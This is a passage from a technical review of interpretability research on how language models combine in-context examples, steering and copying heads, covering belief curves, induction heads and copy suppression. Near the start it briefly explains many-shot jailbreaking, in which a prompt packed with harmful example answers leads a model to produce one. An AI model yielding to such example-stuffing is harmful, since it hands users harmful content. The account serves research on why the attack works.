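and with c standing for $A/(1-a)$, the log-odds of H after N examples are

$$L(N) = b + c\,N^{1-a}$$

Here b is the prior, c is the strength of the evidence, and a is the discount, which lies between 0 and 1. When a = 0, every example counts in full. The closer a is to 1, the less the later examples add.

In an invented case, let b = −6, c = 2 and a = 0.5. The fourth example adds 0.54 to the log-odds and the ninth adds only 0.34, but the probability still rises steeply in the middle of the range. The last two columns show the effect of adding 2 to the prior.

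| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of H | Log-odds, prior raised by 2 | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.98 |

The midpoint, where H becomes more likely than not, comes from setting the log-odds to zero:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{c}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

This gives 9 examples with the original prior and 4 with the raised one. The curve offers an explanation of many-shot jailbreaking, in which filling a prompt with examples of harmful answers eventually leads the model to produce one itself. The first few examples barely affect the output and a few more change it completely, even though the log-odds rise throughout.

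### Testing the curve

To change the prior without changing the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state. They recorded the state at one layer after answers that fit the personality and after answers that didn't, and subtracted the averages to get a direction. Then they added m times this direction while the model read a prompt. If the model represents H along a straight line, each unit of m should add the same amount s to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains:

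$$L(N,m) = b + s\,m + c\,N^{1-a}$$

This prediction could have failed. If examples made the model more or less sensitive to steering, no single value of s would fit.

The main experiments used five sets of questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?". Three covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered nihilistic views. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 answered examples. For each model and question set, the researchers averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random prompts for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They then fitted the four parameters to these 725 averages.

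They then left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing values. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger than most models in this literature and needed only a few examples to adopt the personalities. The correlation between predicted and actual midpoints was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the three smaller models.

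The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tended to display, such as an interest in science. In another task, the models needed many more examples to learn a scrambled set of labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, and the correlation was 0.96.

The straight-line assumption holds only over a limited range. With strong steering, the probability of the matching answer drifted towards 50%, even after a long run of examples. Steering also had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. In the models where it worked, it worked only at one or a few layers.

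The researchers held out steering strengths, but every fit included all the example counts. The results therefore support the claim that steering and examples add in log-odds more directly than they support the power law in N.

The questions rule out one simple kind of copying, in which a head promotes whichever answer has occurred more often. "Yes" was the matching answer for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so such a head would stay near 50%. The experiment repeated the relation between statement and answer, so it is good evidence about repeated patterns but only indirect evidence about a repeated word such as "Calculator".

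### When evidence adds but the word's log-odds don't

Bigelow and colleagues assume that H determines the answer, so the probability of H equals the probability of the matching answer. With a repeated word these are different numbers. Suppose H is "this text repeats its words", and "Calculator" has a probability of 0.5 if H is true and 0.001 if it is false. Then

$$p(\text{Calculator}) = 0.5\,p(H) + 0.001\,(1-p(H))$$

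This has the same form as a cache mixture, except that the weight is the probability of H, which the context can change.

In an example of the four-prompt test, the log-odds of H are −3 with neither influence, and context and repetition each add 3, so the log-odds are 0 with one influence and +3 with both. The probability of "Calculator" is then 0.025 with neither, 0.25 with one and 0.48 with both, and its log-odds against all other tokens are −3.68, −1.10 and −0.09. The interaction in the log-odds of "Calculator" is about −1.6, even though the two influences add exactly in the log-odds of H.

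An experimenter who measured only the word's probability would conclude that context and repetition weaken each other, because that probability can't rise above 0.5 however strong the evidence for H becomes. The effects of context and repetition on a planted word can therefore fail to be additive even if the evidence view is correct. A proper test needs an output that tracks the hypothesis closely, as the yes-or-no answers do.

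### Counting with two layers

The fitted curve doesn't explain how a network could combine evidence with a prior. Small transformers trained on Markov chains provide a partial answer. In the simplest Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences from Markov chains with two or three symbols. They drew new transition probabilities for every sequence, so the model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence.

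The best estimate combines counts with a prior. Suppose there are V symbols and, before the sequence starts, all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. If the current symbol has already had n successors, and m was the successor $n_m$ times, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(m) = \frac{n_m + 1}{n + V}$$

With three symbols, if A came next on three of four earlier occasions, adding 1 to each symbol's count gives A an estimated probability of 4/7, or 0.57, compared with a raw frequency of 0.75. The added 1s are pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that represent the prior and matter less as real observations accumulate.

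The trained models came close to this optimum, and their attention followed the induction circuit. The second layer attended to every token that had come after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Averaging over these tokens gives their frequencies, so Edelman and colleagues call the second-layer heads statistical induction heads. A one-layer model failed to learn the task.

The models learned simpler solutions before they developed the circuit. Their predictions started out uniform, then reflected how often each symbol occurred overall, and then shifted abruptly to reflect what tended to follow the current symbol. When the researchers trained models on chains where overall frequency was uninformative, the models learned much faster, which suggests that the frequency-based solution had delayed the better one. Models with three heads per layer also learned chains in which the next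 symbol depends on the previous two.

The attention circuit averages tokens and so produces frequencies, but the final softmax computes probabilities from logits. Edelman and colleagues note that rescaling the frequencies linearly is only an approximation, though it can get close to the optimal prediction error.

### Weighting partial matches

Exact matches become rare as the context to match gets longer. A model that counted only exact matches would also give zero probability to any token that had never followed one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that an induction circuit can avoid both problems by giving some weight to partial matches.

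Suppose the circuit compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position j, and let $r_j$ be how many of them agree, place by place. Position j then acts as a vote for the token that stands there, with a weight that grows exponentially with the match:

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_{j:\,x_j=m} e^{\beta r_j}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

β is the weight per matched token. The terms with κ come from an optional start token at the beginning of the text, and they disappear if there isn't one.

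The exponential comes from the softmax in the attention layer. Each first-layer head copies the token a fixed distance back into each position, with one head for each distance. The second-layer head then adds β to a position's attention score for every token that matches. Each further match therefore multiplies the vote by $e^\beta$, just as each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

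As an invented example, let k = 2 and leave out the start token. In the text so far, one full match preceded A, five one-token matches preceded B, and twenty positions with no match preceded other tokens. With β = 2, the vote for A is $e^4$, or about 54.6. The five votes for B add up to $5e^2$, or about 36.9, and the votes for other tokens add up to 20.

| Weight per matched token | A | B | Other tokens |
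|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When β is zero, the estimator only counts how often each token has occurred, and when β is very large, it counts only exact matches. A overtakes B when β exceeds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, because one full match then outweighs five partial ones.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that these votes are equivalent to a mixture of n-gram models, which are simpler models that predict from the last two tokens, the last one or none. (Unlike the classical versions, theirs also count matches that skip a token.) With β = 2, the mixture in this example gives 37% of the weight to two-token matches, 40% to one-token matches and 23% to overall frequency. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method, also mixes n-gram models, but with fixed weights. Here the weights depend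 on which matches the text contains, so if there is no full match, the prediction relies on the shorter ones.

The start token works like the pseudo-counts in Edelman and colleagues' formula. Because its score is the same for every text, it can contribute a constant amount spread equally over the vocabulary. With very sharp matching and a suitable κ, the estimator becomes $(n_m+\alpha)/(n+\alpha V)$, where n counts only exact matches and α is the pseudo-count. With five symbols and α = 1, a single match followed by A gives A a probability of 0.33, compared with 1 without the start token.

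### A different law for repetition

If every further match is also followed by A, the probability of A in this example reaches 0.50 after three matches, 0.67 after seven and 0.80 after fifteen. The log-odds grow with the logarithm of the count. In the belief curve, they grow as a power of the count, so a doubling late in the prompt adds more than an early one. In the earlier case, going from 4 to 8 examples adds 1.7 to the log-odds, and going from 8 to 16 adds 2.3.

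The circuit therefore doesn't implement the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. The circuit estimates an unknown frequency, and its estimate allows for a true rate of 80% even after fifteen successes in fifteen trials. The curve compares two fixed hypotheses, one that fits every example and one that fits none. Both treat repetition as evidence, but they differ in how quickly confidence should grow with each repetition, and neither alone is enough to predict what happens when a passage repeats without end.

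### What the circuits establish

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can compute their estimator by writing down weights that do so. The proof uses a simplified architecture with no MLPs, in which each layer's output is concatenated with the earlier ones instead of added to them. It doesn't show that training will produce these weights, or which value of β is best.

The evidence about training comes from experiments on chains of five symbols in which the next symbol depends on the previous two. In one version of the task, contexts that share their most recent symbol tend to have similar successors, so a partial match is informative. The trained models spread their attention over full and partial matches, and gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than to one on the older symbol. Their predictions were better than estimates using any fixed pseudo-count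 the researchers tried. A version of the hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers did as well as the fully trained models, and a standard small transformer with MLPs and layer normalisation developed the same attention pattern.

In the other version, each pair of symbols has its own unrelated probabilities, so a partial match gives no information about what comes next. Models with a start token attended to exact matches and the start token, as the theory predicts. Models without one still used partial matches, in place of pseudo-counts, to spread some probability over tokens that hadn't yet followed an exact match. Their predictions approached the optimum. Attention to partial matches is therefore compatible with both weighing evidence and simple hedging.

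All these experiments used synthetic chains, and D'Angelo and colleagues leave deep models and natural text to future work. Experiments with slightly richer synthetic languages already raise doubts about how much a model infers. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, generated strings from random automata, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. A learner that used the evidence fully would work out which automaton produced the strings. They compared a 12-layer transformer's predictions with those of several alternatives, measuring the distance on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap).

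| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| n-gram frequencies with learned smoothing | 0.16 |
| Smoothed three-token model | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to infer the automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to smoothed counts than to the true language. A head in an eight-layer model attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens, and it didn't seem to favour positions where the automaton had been in the same state. The transformer's activations still contained some information about the hidden state, since a separate small network could predict from them whether two positions shared a state, and could do so more accurately than from the activations of other architectures.

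The counting mechanism also seems useful outside synthetic languages. Akyürek and colleagues built heads of this kind into language models with 340 million parameters, and perplexity on ordinary text fell by up to 6.7%.

### Does a good fit show a belief?

Critics of the evidence view can object that an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of belief, because anything that raises the log-odds smoothly will produce one after the softmax. If the copying heads of the summing view raised the log-odds in proportion to the square root of N, they would produce the same curve as in the invented case without any hypothesis about the text. Steering also adds a vector to the residual stream, so a supporter of the summing view would expect its effect to add to that of the examples.

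Averaging strengthens the objection. Even if the model switched abruptly from one answer to the other on each prompt, at a different value of N each time, the average over 100 prompts would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their curve fits averages better than it fits the raw data. They also don't compare it with a rival formula fitted to the same averages, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the Bayesian form fits better than another S-shaped one.

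Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models against a requirement of Bayesian learning, without fitting a curve. When the order of the data is irrelevant, as with coin flips, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose the learner gives the next flip a 0.6 chance of heads, and would move to 0.7 after heads and 0.45 after tails. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, which matches its current prediction. If the average were higher, the learner would expect its prediction to rise and should already have raised it. In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this requirement, and that their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should. They concluded that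 in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This counts against the claim that models update exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Bigelow and colleagues' formula already departs from the rule, because an ideal learner with independent examples would not need the discount. They can defend the formula on the grounds that, after being fitted to some steering strengths, it predicted the model's behaviour at others, including where the answer would flip. It also related the effect of changing the text to the effect of changing the network's internal state.

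Model activations provide some evidence as well. A LessWrong post, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, reproduces an experiment in which Llama 3.2 1B reads random integers and predicts the next one. As the researcher varied one parameter of the distribution that generated the integers, the model's activations traced a smooth curve. This suggests that the model keeps an estimate of the distribution, though it doesn't show that the estimate changes by Bayes' rule. If beliefs generally lie along curves, that might explain why steering activations in a straight line stops working when it goes too far.

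The experiments so far give good reason to think that examples and steering act on a common quantity, and that this quantity is close to additive in log-odds. They give much less reason to describe what examples contribute as "evidence" rather than "copying that grows with N". *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) addresses that choice by fitting a similar curve to a task in which competing graphs could have generated the prompt.

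Prompts with conflicting examples would be another way to separate the two. Bigelow and colleagues used only consistent prompts, but their likelihood formula also covers conflicting ones, because it counts an answer that doesn't fit H as evidence against H. In the invented case, sixteen consistent examples give H a probability of 0.88. If four of the sixteen contradict H, the evidence is 2 × (12 − 4)/√16, or 4, and the probability should fall to 0.12, the same as after only four consistent examples. The formula doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so the probability should be the same whether the four contrary answers come first or last. A mechanism that copied mainly from recent examples would respond to the contrary answers much more strongly if they came last.

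## The view that context decides whether copying happens

The interactive view holds that the rest of the prompt affects how much attention a copying head gives to a repeated word, which is the main objection to simply adding the effects of copying and context. The same earlier word may therefore make a prediction more likely in one sentence, have no effect in another and make it less likely in a third.

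### Turning a copying head on and off

The same planted word can match a head's query closely in one sentence and hardly at all in another. When nothing matches, the head's attention weights must still add up to one, so trained heads put much of their attention on a "sink", often the first token, which adds almost nothing to the prediction. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that distant commas, articles and line breaks serve much the same purpose. They received about a sixth of the attention outside the sink but supplied nothing relevant to the query.

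Because of the softmax, a modest change in the matching score can shift most of a head's attention from the sink to the planted word. Suppose the sink scores 5 and only the sink and the planted word receive attention. The planted word gets 1.8% of the attention if it scores 1 and 98.2% if it scores 9. If full attention would add 6 to the planted word's logit, a score of 1 adds 0.1 and a score of 9 adds 5.9.

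Most of the induction circuit's dependence on context is in its later step, the induction heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared each head's output with the average expected from the token types involved. Induction heads departed from this average far more than the previous-token heads that feed them. An induction head selects a token based on the pattern in the particular text, but a previous-token head produces its output before the query exists, so that output can't depend on what will be useful later.

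### Copy suppression

Some heads do the opposite of copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, introduced the idea to explain a puzzle in GPT-2 small. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found "negative" heads that consistently lowered the score of the right answer. McDougall and colleagues showed that one of these, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), has a more general job, which they illustrate with the prompt "All's fair in love and":

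1. Earlier layers copy "love" from the context, so the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next token.
2. L10H7 forms its query from that residual stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", and the head attends there.
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war" to win.

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing switched the head off, and the model completed the phrase with a second "love".

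In this mechanism, repetition and context interact by construction, because the head acts only when the model is predicting a word that has already occurred. If the model predicts "love" but the word hasn't occurred, the head has no earlier position to attend to, and when the word has occurred but the model isn't predicting it, the head's query doesn't match that position.

Suppose a word's log-odds start at −4 in the four-prompt test. A context that makes the word more likely adds 3, an earlier occurrence of the word adds 2 through the copying heads, and the suppressing head subtracts 1.5 when the prompt has both.

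| Log-odds of the word | Has not occurred | Has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Context doesn't favour it** | −4 | −2 |
| **Context favours it** | −1 | −0.5 |

If the effects simply added, the last cell would be +1, so the interaction is −1.5, all due to the suppressing head. A real head is less all-or-nothing than this, because copying alone makes a word somewhat more predicted. But even if suppression grew smoothly with the predicted score, a favourable context would still add less to a word that had occurred than to one that hadn't.

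### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps on the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how L10H7 would change all the logits if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token's logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. They then built a query from the model's representation of each token when predicting it, and compared this query with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the same token 95.7% of the time. The match was much worse when the query represented a token the model had read rather than one it was predicting, so the head isn't simply attending to duplicates of the current word.

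On real text, half of the head's benefit came from the 5% of predictions where it helped most, and 80% of a sample of those predictions showed all three steps.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour the account covers, they deleted everything else it does. They kept only its lowering of attended tokens, and only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. The measure was KL divergence, which is how far an output distribution has moved from the original:

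$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect averaged out}}}$$

The result was 76.9%, which is high for a component of a language model on ordinary text. But the same kinds of restriction preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, so zero is not the right baseline. The figure also falls to 45% when the measure is the absolute change in prediction error.

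Step 2 is the least certain part of the account. In the deletion test, the researchers themselves chose the strongly predicted tokens. When they instead recalculated the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream that directly encodes each prediction, they recovered only 25% of its effect. Allowing for related words and fitting an adjustment for every token raised this to 61%. *All's Fair in Love and Love* names the query as the project's main gap. There is good evidence that L10H7 suppresses repeated words that the model is about to predict, but something else that accompanies the prediction also helps direct its attention.

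The head suppresses more than exact repeats. After "prisons" it also lowers "prison", but it has little effect on most function words, such as "of" and "the". It also counteracts induction heads, and of all the heads in GPT-2 small it most strongly lowers the token that would continue a repeated random sequence. Removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads, but they found similar ones in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs of them in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Campregher and colleagues argue in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies* that related suppression may explain why some heads favour a known fact over a false planted one.

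Context can also lower a word's odds against alternatives without suppressing the word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that when a prompt negates a word such as "Europe", middle-layer attention mostly promotes alternatives. Suppression of words related to the negated one was detectable in only somewhat more than 30% of examples. Promoting an alternative and suppressing "Europe" both lower the log-odds of "Europe" against that alternative, so a drop alone is not evidence of copy suppression.

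### Copying before suppression

If copying and suppression are separate mechanisms, a model might learn one before the other. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters learn to copy first, and get a simple task wrong until they learn to suppress copying.

The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs once. Dahiya and Blondin counted a model as correct if it gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Accuracy started near 50%, dropped to between 29% and 36% within the first 2,000 training steps, and later rose almost to 100%. The drop also occurred in all nine further training runs they examined at the smallest size, while the smallest model's predictions of ordinary text kept improving. At the low point the models rarely gave either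 name as their top choice, so the drop means that they preferred the wrong one of two unlikely words.

To find the cause, the researchers selected heads whose removal helped the right name, then tested them on new names and sentences. In the smallest model, they selected 21 of 144 heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with an average from prompts without a repeated name raised the log-odds of the right name by 0.80 in that model, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the larger models. The researchers also changed which name the heads received from the first mention of "John", without changing the prompt. The logit of "John" fell and that of the substituted name rose, which is good evidence that the heads were copying a name.

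They then took the head that lowered the repeated name the most at the end of training and traced it back to the low point.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Its attention to the repeated name, low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Its attention to the repeated name, end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Log-odds of right over repeated name, low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
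| The same, with the trained head transplanted | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the eventual improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The table lists attention values for the second mention of the name. A thousand steps after the low point, as performance recovered, the head's attention in the 160-million-parameter model had already reached 0.849.

The most informative result is the transplant, in which Dahiya and Blondin copied only this head's final weights into the early model, which then ran on its own internal states. The preference reversed, so the early model must already have been computing much of what the head needs to find and suppress the repeated name. It had copying heads, but nothing yet limited their output. Other components also matter, since most of the improvement remained unexplained at two of the three model sizes.

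The study compares stages of training rather than prompts, so it doesn't measure the interaction between context and repetition. It is also unclear whether its suppressing head is the same type as L10H7. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 attends to the name the model is about to give, and on this task it makes the right answer slightly less likely. The Pythia heads attend to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and may respond to the repetition itself rather than to a prediction. Either way, a second mention of "John" makes "John" less likely in the trained models, whereas copying alone would make it more likely.

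### The same word after a different sentence

A more direct test keeps a repeated word and changes the sentence around it. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) does this with lists that look redundant. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" sounds odd alone, but makes sense if she may study physics in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France.

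In the main condition, an opening sentence sets up two such pairs of options, with "France" in both. In the control, the opening sentence only mentions the countries, as in "Lucas keeps thinking about visiting France, Germany, and Italy, but especially France". Both openings contain "France" twice and lead into a list that stops just before its last item. People completed the list with the repeated country 72.3% of the time in the main condition and 28.2% of the time in the control.

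Boguraev and colleagues ran 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and recorded which of the three candidates was most probable. With one exception, models above about 400 million parameters mostly chose the repeated item in the main condition and another candidate in the control. The smallest model tended to repeat the most recent country in the control, giving "Germany or Germany".

They then examined nine heads in Llama-2-7B that Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) had identified as copying heads by intervening on them in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Just before the last item of the list, these heads attended strongly to the opening sentence's second "France" in the main condition but not in the control.

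Activation patching showed that the two occurrences of "France" also carry different information. The researchers took the model's internal state at one of them and inserted it at an ambiguous "France" in a later sentence. The state from the physics pair made "for physics" a more likely continuation, and the state from the mathematics pair did the same for "for math". Since the word is identical, the difference must come from its surroundings. Context therefore affects both whether a head attends to a repeated word and what information the head reads from it.

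The attention result has a simpler explanation than the study's account of meaning, though. When the countries appear in the same order, the opening contains "Germany or France" and the unfinished list ends in "Germany or". An induction head that matches those two tokens would attend to that "France", whereas the control contains no such string. The heads also attended much less when the opening had "France or Germany". The models' choices were similarly sensitive to order, but order had no significant effect on people. A reviewer suggested a control with the same pairs but no physics or mathematics, which would help separate the two explanations. Boguraev and colleagues expected this control to behave like the main condition, because the pairing alone suggests two different contexts.

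The interactive view doesn't require the heads to respond to meaning. Even if they only match patterns, the effect of having seen "France" still depends on the words around it and on the words just before the prediction. But the study doesn't rule out addition in the log-odds. It ranked candidates, which creates the same threshold problem as accuracy, and it had no conditions in which "France" appeared only once.

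### Counting suppression as a negative term

Supporters of the summing view can accept all of this and treat a suppressing head as a negative term in the sum. If copying heads add 5 to the log-odds of "love" over "war" and a suppressing head subtracts 2, repetition adds a net 3. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 affects prediction error mostly by changing the logits directly rather than by acting through later layers. A negative term is therefore a fair description of what the head does within one run.

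Splitting the log-odds into separate contributions is a poor guide to what happens when one of them changes. Suppose the copying heads add 5 to the log-odds of "love" and a suppressing head subtracts 2. If an experimenter switches off the copying heads but leaves "love" in the prompt, keeping the other terms fixed predicts that the suppressing head will still contribute −2. But if nothing else predicts "love", that head has nothing to suppress and its contribution is close to 0, so switching off the copying heads lowers the log-odds by only about 3.

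GPT-2 small behaves this way in the task with "Mary" and "John", where the negative term depends on the positive ones. When McDougall and colleagues removed the model's three main copying heads, later heads made up for part of the loss. L10H7 and a second suppressing head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they now lowered the right name's score less. When the researchers instead replaced the input these two heads receive from the copying heads, their preference for attending to the right name almost disappeared. The difference in attention between the names fell to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other.

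Larger models show a similar dependence when they write lists. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They considered whether recall and the avoidance of repeats simply add in the residual stream. Their results partly fit this, since the MLPs promote all three answers at every step, including those already given, and late attention layers then lower the earlier ones. But the MLPs also lower the earlier answers, and do so less when the researchers block attention to those answers, so the MLPs' contribution also changes with what attention supplies. The analysis covers only lists the models got right, with one prompt wording for each model and topic.

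A suppressing head can respond to a copying head's output only if it is in a later layer. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found that, in small transformers trained to sort lists, some suppressing heads run in parallel with the copying heads. It would be correct to keep such a head's term fixed when a copying head is removed, although a new prompt could still change the suppressing head's attention.

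Under the summing view, predicting the effect of a repetition in a new prompt would require a rule for how strongly each suppressing head acts. For a head like L10H7, that rule would have to combine how strongly the model predicts a word with whether the word has already occurred, which would make it an interaction. Supporters of the interactive view don't have the rule either, because McDougall and colleagues don't explain precisely when or how strongly suppression acts in different contexts.

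## Which earlier occurrence the model follows

An induction head continues A B … A with B, but this rule is ambiguous when A has occurred several times with different tokens after it. In the text "She drove to Paris. She drove to Paris. She flew to Rome. She walked to Madrid. She flew to", the most recent earlier "to" comes before "Madrid", and the most frequent successor is "Paris". The best match is the "to" before "Rome", because both it and the final "to" follow "flew".

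The statistical induction heads that Edelman and colleagues found average over every earlier "to", which favours "Paris". The weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues derived favours "Rome" if it gives enough weight to an extra matching word. Neither favours recent text, so a model that predicted "Madrid" would need some other mechanism.

### One repeated word

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* covers the simplest case, in which the word has occurred only once before. The researchers adapted free recall, a memory experiment in which people study a list and then recall its words in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall a word that was next to it in the list, more often the one after it than the one before.

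The researchers gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They recorded each list word's probability of coming next as a function of its lag, which is its distance from the repeated word's first appearance. The word just after that first appearance has a lag of +1. To remove the effect of associations between words, such as "blue" and "sky", they averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles of the list.

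Five of the eight models tested gave their highest probability to lag +1, the next word in the list. The eight were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Base Mistral favoured lag 0, repeating the word itself, and both Llama models gave nearly the same probability to every lag. Unlike people, the models showed no general preference for other nearby words. Llama, Mistral and Gemma also slightly favoured words near the end of the list.

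Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found a more human-like pattern inside GPT-2 small. The attention scores of its induction heads fell off gradually on both sides of the repeated word and were higher after it than before it. They measured the scores before the softmax, which exaggerates differences, so gradual scores are compatible with sharply peaked predictions.

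Some of the peaks were tiny. Base Qwen gave lag +1 a probability of 0.17%, less than the 0.2% each word would get if the model split its prediction equally among all 500. The peak stands out only because the other list words got even less.

| Probability of the word at lag +1 (base models) | Intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 other heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
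| Mistral | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

The ablations support a role for induction heads, more clearly in some models than in others. In base Gemma, removing random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score reduced the peak almost as much as removing induction heads did. In Llama, the same control raised the probability ninefold, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against copying. The instruction-tuned models gave a clearer contrast. Mistral's probability was 1.4% with 100 induction heads removed and 6.9% with 100 other heads removed. The results for larger ablations are harder to trust because, for three of the four base models, the published values for 150 and 250 heads are identical to five decimal places, as are those for 200 and 300.

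Llama can copy a list despite its flat curve. In a second experiment, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then a new list for the model to copy. The instruction-tuned Llama continued in the right order with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads. The examples made it obvious that the task was to copy, whereas one repeated word among 500 gives little reason to expect the list to start again.

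### Several successors with equal claims

In *Temporal Dependencies*, the repeated word had only one earlier successor. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used prompts with several. An anchor word appeared between 3 and 40 times, each time followed by random tokens, and then once more at the end. The researchers recorded the probability of each token that had directly followed the anchor, averaged over 5,000 prompts.

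The averaging controls for the identity of the tokens. A model assigns some tokens higher probability than others in any text, but because every position draws from the same pool, these differences average out across positions. The successors and the words before each anchor are random, so frequency and match quality are also equal on average. Any consistent difference in the successors' probabilities must therefore come from their position.

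All seven models gave the successors more probability than the tokens around them, but differed in which successors they favoured. Mistral favoured the latest ones and Falcon-Mamba the earliest. Gemma favoured those in the middle of the prompt when there were few repetitions and those at the end when there were many. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses the text into a running state instead of using attention, so position preferences are not unique to transformers. Each successor also became less likely as the number of successors grew. In Mistral, the probability fell from roughly 5% with three successors to a few tenths of a percent with forty.

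A second experiment tested match quality against recency. The prompt contained five short episodes, with 200 random tokens between episodes. Each episode consisted of a distinctive token, the shared anchor and a target. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, so its last token matched all five anchors but its last two tokens matched only that episode.

The four transformers and RecurrentGemma, a recurrent model, gave the highest probability to the matching episode's target in most positions, even when other episodes came later. The competing targets also gained some probability. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma still generally gave the correct target more probability when its episode was near the end. Removing induction heads often made the correct target stand out less.

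### When the prompt asks for the latest value

A model may fail to follow the latest occurrence even when the prompt asks for it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values for 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", then asked for the current value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were earlier values of the same key. Accuracy still fell with more updates when Wang and Sun kept the prompt length constant. Telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped.

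*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used similar prompts but asked for either the first or the latest value of a key. It tested 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced these two, but they are much larger than most models in this literature. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300 values per key, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

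Every model scored better overall on the first value than on the latest, although the gap was slight for Claude Opus 4.5 and very large for OpenAI's o1. When asked for the latest value, models gave an earlier value of the same key in 56% of their wrong answers. Some individual scores are odd enough to suggest problems with the test. For example, one small Llama model's accuracy on the first value was 0% with three values per key and 76% with 300.

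These results rule out a strong general tendency to follow the latest occurrence. They don't show which value the models would produce in an ordinary continuation, because the task required them to interpret a question and report dozens of answers.

### Different preferences in one layer

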